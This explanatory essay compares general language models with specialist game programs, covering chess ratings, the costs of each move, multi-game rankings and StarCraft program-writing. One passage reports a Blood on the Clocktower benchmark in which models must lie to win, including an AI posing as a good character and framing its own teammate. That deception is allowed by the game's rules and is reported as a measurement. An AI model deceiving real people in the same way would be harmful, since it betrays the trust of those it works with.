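The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. For example, a robot might have a button that opens a door 70% of the time, though nobody watching knows that figure. The robot can succeed in two ways. It can wave, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times, or it can nod, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome, and its first movement shows which one it picked.

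| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Nod |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Nod |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Wave |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Wave |

The robot switches from nodding to waving when k goes from 6 to 7. This happens only if the button works between about 65% and 74% of the time, so the observer has learned roughly how reliable the button is. More presses narrow the range, and a less competent robot widens it because it may switch a little early or late. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole model.

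The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, the rules never change, every state can eventually lead to every other, and the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Real agents also fail completely at some goals, which breaks the condition on δ. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered a good model, as long as the agents did well on average.

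The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. They proved that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best. The theorem also doesn't cover an Atari network that has learned to raise one score, which cannot accept other goals. Even a capable agent may know little about very rare events.

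The theorem shows that a model of the environment can be extracted from the agent, but not that the agent uses it to plan. That model also covers only the agent's own environment. An agent that could achieve any goal in Minecraft would have to contain a good model of Minecraft, but not of chemistry or French. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to expect that learning to act will improve a model's writing. But it does make JAT's better play when it also had to predict what it would see next less surprising, because a capable agent needs much of that knowledge anyway.

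*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. The model an observer can extract from a randomised agent is less accurate.

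## 2026: general models compared with specialists

A general language model can play many games with one set of weights, but a specialist is usually stronger at any one game and takes far less compute to run. Chess is the best game for measuring the difference because it has very strong specialist programs and several groups have rated language models on it.

Most of these ratings are Elo ratings. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

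1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only the difference between ratings matters, and only among players rated on the same scale.

### From illegal moves to master strength

Bhaskar and colleagues explain that general language models were hard to adapt to chess, so researchers long tested them on parts of the game. In 2023, researchers were still testing whether models could keep track of the board. By December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) could rate models on whole games, using a scale tied to chess.com. The site's average member is rated 611, and its highest-rated member, Magnus Carlsen, is rated 2839. OpenAI's o3, set to low reasoning effort, was the only rated model to rate above the average member.

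The transformer design allows strong play. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained a transformer only to predict a chess engine's evaluations, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe its play as near-superhuman. DeepMind followed in 2025 with a language model that was trained on several board games and could plan either with an outside search program or within its own output. Both models had a much narrower range than a general model.

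Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, has compared general models at chess in its Game Arena since 2025. The paper *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each turn, the model receives the position and the moves so far as text, and must reply with one legal move. It has no engine and no list of legal moves. It loses if it gives four illegal answers in a row.

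Weak models often came close to losing this way. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five extra attempts per game, and often more than ten. Most of these attempts came after the opening, probably in part because the models had memorised standard openings. A common error was leaving the king in check. The best Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 extra attempts per game.

According to Chessdom, o3 won the Game Arena's first chess exhibition. By November 2026, it was 17th of 39 models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) gives it a chess rating of 931, on a scale where the weakest model has 0. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1648, and GPT-6 Astra has 1437. By the formula above, o3 would score less than 2% against Carbon. Newer models are not always better at chess. Claude Opus 5, released more than a year after o3, has a rating of 693.

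### Beside Stockfish

*scct unofficial 5* (2026), a hobbyist's ranking of chess engines, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3803. That rating comes from games between engines, so subtracting a language model's rating from it would be meaningless. Bhaskar and colleagues provide a better comparison. They rated models on the scale of the chess website Lichess and counted how often a model's move was a mistake, meaning that it cut the expected win rate by at least 10% according to Stockfish's evaluation. They used 1,000 positions from human games.

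| Player | Lichess scale | Moves that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Not rated on this scale | 0%, by definition |
| Leela network, without search | 2987 | – |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 | – |
| QUEEN | 2697 | 2.9% |
| Median FIDE Master | 2470 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 26.4% |

Leela is an open-source chess engine whose network evaluates positions. At Sol's error rate, a player would make five or six mistakes in a 42-move game, and Stockfish would exploit most of them.

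The newest models are missing from this table, but three models have ratings on both scales, which allows a rough conversion. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Luna by 614 points in the Game Arena and by 379 on Lichess, so one Arena point corresponds to roughly 0.6 to 1 Lichess point. Carbon is 333 Arena points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would put it at about 2,400 to 2,530 on Lichess. This is close to the median FIDE Master, a title two levels below grandmaster. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the three models and the two groups tested them under different conditions. Even at 2,530, Carbon would have an expected score of about 7% against the Leela network, which plays without search.

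### The computation behind one chess move

General models and specialists differ more in cost than in strength. Plomecka and colleagues report that Carbon used an average of 16,255 tokens per chess move, costing 15.96 cents. A game with about 42 moves per side costs $6.74.

The Leela network has 240 million weights and reads the board as 64 tokens, one per square. A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so one Leela move takes about

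2 × 240 million × 64 = 31 billion operations

Google has not published Carbon's size. Suppose it used only as many weights per token as Leela, which is surely far too low. It would still need

2 × 240 million × 16,255 = 7.8 trillion operations

This is 254 times as much computation for a weaker move. If Carbon uses 24 billion weights per token, the ratio is about 25,000.

More expensive models don't reliably play better chess. Gemini 3.7 Flash costs 1.19 cents per move and Astra costs 30.67 cents, but their ratings are only 38 points apart and the margins of error overlap.

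A specialist doesn't need a neural network. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested low-cost models on a newly invented strategy game. The strongest player was an ordinary search program that called no models, while small language models did no better than random moves. Two models running on a local computer took about 1.3 seconds per decision and never made an illegal move, but lost all 100 games to a player that followed fixed rules. A programmer had written the game's rules into the search program, an advantage that a language model doesn't need.

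### The same models in ten games

Chess results alone can give a misleading picture of a general model. Plomecka and colleagues, including senior author Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind, compared the 39 models over 147,015 matches in ten games. The games include chess, checkers, poker, bargaining over a shared pool of objects, and Dots and Boxes, in which players draw lines to complete squares. In the overall rating, which weights each game equally, Carbon leads with 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356.

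The order changes a great deal from game to game. This table gives each model's rank among the 39, or among 28 in poker:

| Model | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Poker | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 39 | Not rated | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 30 |

Carbon, the best model overall, came last at Dots and Boxes, a children's game. It used 46,326 tokens per turn there, more than twice as many as any other model, so it may have had trouble finishing its reasoning and giving an answer. This poor result doesn't show in the averages. Plomecka and colleagues also combine the results into scores for six skills, and Carbon is at or near the top in all of them, including spatial reasoning, which their expert raters considered very important in Dots and Boxes.

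An earlier round of the Game Arena had the same kind of reversal. Gemini 3 Pro led at chess, where the whole board is visible, but lost money at poker, where some cards are hidden. GPT-5.2 was fourth at chess and won the most at poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was too cautious. When the other player raised before the shared cards appeared, it folded 44% of its hands, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2.

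The gap between the best and worst models also varies by game. In chess it is 1,648 points, so the worst model has almost no chance of beating the best. In bargaining it is 317 points, which still gives the worst model an expected score of 14% against the best.

These ratings compare language models only with one another, so first place among the 39 models doesn't show how far the winner is from the best specialists. Perfect or superhuman specialists already exist for some of the games. Mathematicians and programmers have solved checkers, which is a draw with perfect play, and Four in a Row, which the first player can always win. The poker program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017.

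### When talking is the move

Blood on the Clocktower has no such standard. It is a party game of secret roles, like Werewolf, in which the good team has to find and execute the evil team's leader, the Demon. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games for about $20,000, or $52 per game. In each game, copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team.

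Astra did best. It was about 430 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, and would win about 92% of games between them. In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. In private, an evil teammate whose power didn't depend on staying alive suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate, and another player's power then confirmed that he had been evil. The good players now trusted the Demon more than any other player, and evil won.

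This takes planning, a model of what other players believe, and persuasive writing in the same move. A specialist would need much of a general model's ability with language, as Cicero did in Diplomacy, so general models have an advantage here that they lack in chess.

No humans or specialist systems played in the games, however, so nobody can tell whether Astra plays well or only better than other models. The models also had to persuade and deceive only each other. A model can also be better at one side of such a game than the other. On Clocktower Radio, an earlier ranking, MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% of its games as the good team and 58% as the evil one, although it had played only 26 matches.

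Win rates also depend on the game's rules. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight roles in Werewolf, the villagers won 73% of games under the standard rules. The Seer, who can learn other players' roles, announced its own role on the first day, and the Doctor protected it every night. After the researchers changed the rules to prevent this strategy, the villagers won 57% of games.

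### An hour to write a StarCraft player

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests language models on StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of the game AlphaStar played. The game runs at 24 frames per second in these tests, so a model that reasons for several seconds would be far too slow to control an army directly. Instead, each model writes a program that plays for it.

Nine models each made five one-hour attempts. In each attempt, the model started with a combat simulator, a map analyser, the source code of three demonstration players and a program that could only mine resources. It could compile its program, play practice games and read the logs, but had no internet access. The program in the folder at the end of the hour played 18 games against each of 13 opponents.

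Astra's programs had the highest win rate, but they won only 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, the three strongest human-written programs in the comparison. No other model did better against those three. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each won 37% to 39% of their games against the full set of opponents, so one hour was enough to write a program that could compete with the weaker opponents.

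The best predictor of a model's result was how many practice games it played against strong opponents. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon began these games early in the hour, while their programs were still losing. Fable 5.1 was an exception, since it practised almost entirely against weaker programs. Luck also affected the results. Argon's best and worst runs were 18 percentage points apart.

The 7% measures what models can build in an hour, and a longer limit might raise it. But the conditions were easier than in a real tournament. Both sides always played Protoss, one of the game's three races, on three two-player maps.

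### Three routes to specialist play

A general model can try to match a specialist by choosing the moves itself, by calling an existing engine, or by writing a new specialist program. Whether success counts as generality depends on which method the model uses.

The case for calling a model general is simplest when it chooses the moves itself. All of the skill then comes from its weights, and the same weights that play chess can also bargain, bluff and write. However, success at a famous game may depend on how much people have written about it. The web is full of chess games and commentary, and the weaker models opened with legal moves but later made illegal ones, which suggests that some of their skill was memory. Memory is a less convincing explanation for the newest models, given their high scores on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Its possible role is still a good reason not to treat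 a chess rating as a measure of general planning ability.

A model would play by far its best chess by calling an engine. If it copied each position correctly into Stockfish and copied back the reply, it would play at Stockfish's level. One argument for counting this as the model's own ability is that people also use calculators and reference books, and it takes general ability to recognise which tool a problem needs, describe the problem to it and explain the answer. Tool use can also widen the range of problems a system handles, and a user who wants the best move is better served by the engine than by 16,000 tokens of reasoning. But the weakest and strongest models would get the same chess rating, because the level of play would come from Stockfish, so the rating would not measure the ability of either. This approach also fails for any game without an engine, including Blood on the Clocktower.

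QUEEN falls between these two routes, because it contains the Leela network and its language model takes that network's internal signals as input. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) treats it as a language model that puts an engine's judgement into words, and reports that it rates 514 without the engine. That figure comes from a separate version without Leela, which Bhaskar and colleagues trained to play from a written description of the board, rather than from the finished QUEEN with Leela removed. They tested this version after an early stage of training, at which the normal version rated 1782. It lost all 32 of its games, and the 514 rating reflects little more than that.

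The comparison still shows that QUEEN's strength depends on Leela. But QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela, since it chose a different move 54% of the time in 1,000 positions with at least five good moves. It is also 290 points weaker than the network it contains, so some of Leela's skill is lost in the conversion to text.

A model that writes a specialist gives stronger evidence of generality than one that calls an existing specialist, because it has to produce a new player. The same method could work for any game that a program can simulate, and the resulting player can run at full speed without further calls to the model. The StarSkirmish models worked alone for an hour, whereas AlphaZero needed a research team to design its learning method. This is mainly evidence about speed, one of the three measures of generality.

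However, the models relied on a combat simulator, a map analyser and practice opponents that people had written. The finished program is also as narrow as any earlier specialist, since it can't explain its moves or play anything else. With Schema, the model also writes a program but then uses it to plan its own moves, whereas in StarSkirmish the model's work ends when the hour is up. Its weights don't change, so it carries over no knowledge of StarCraft from one program to the next.
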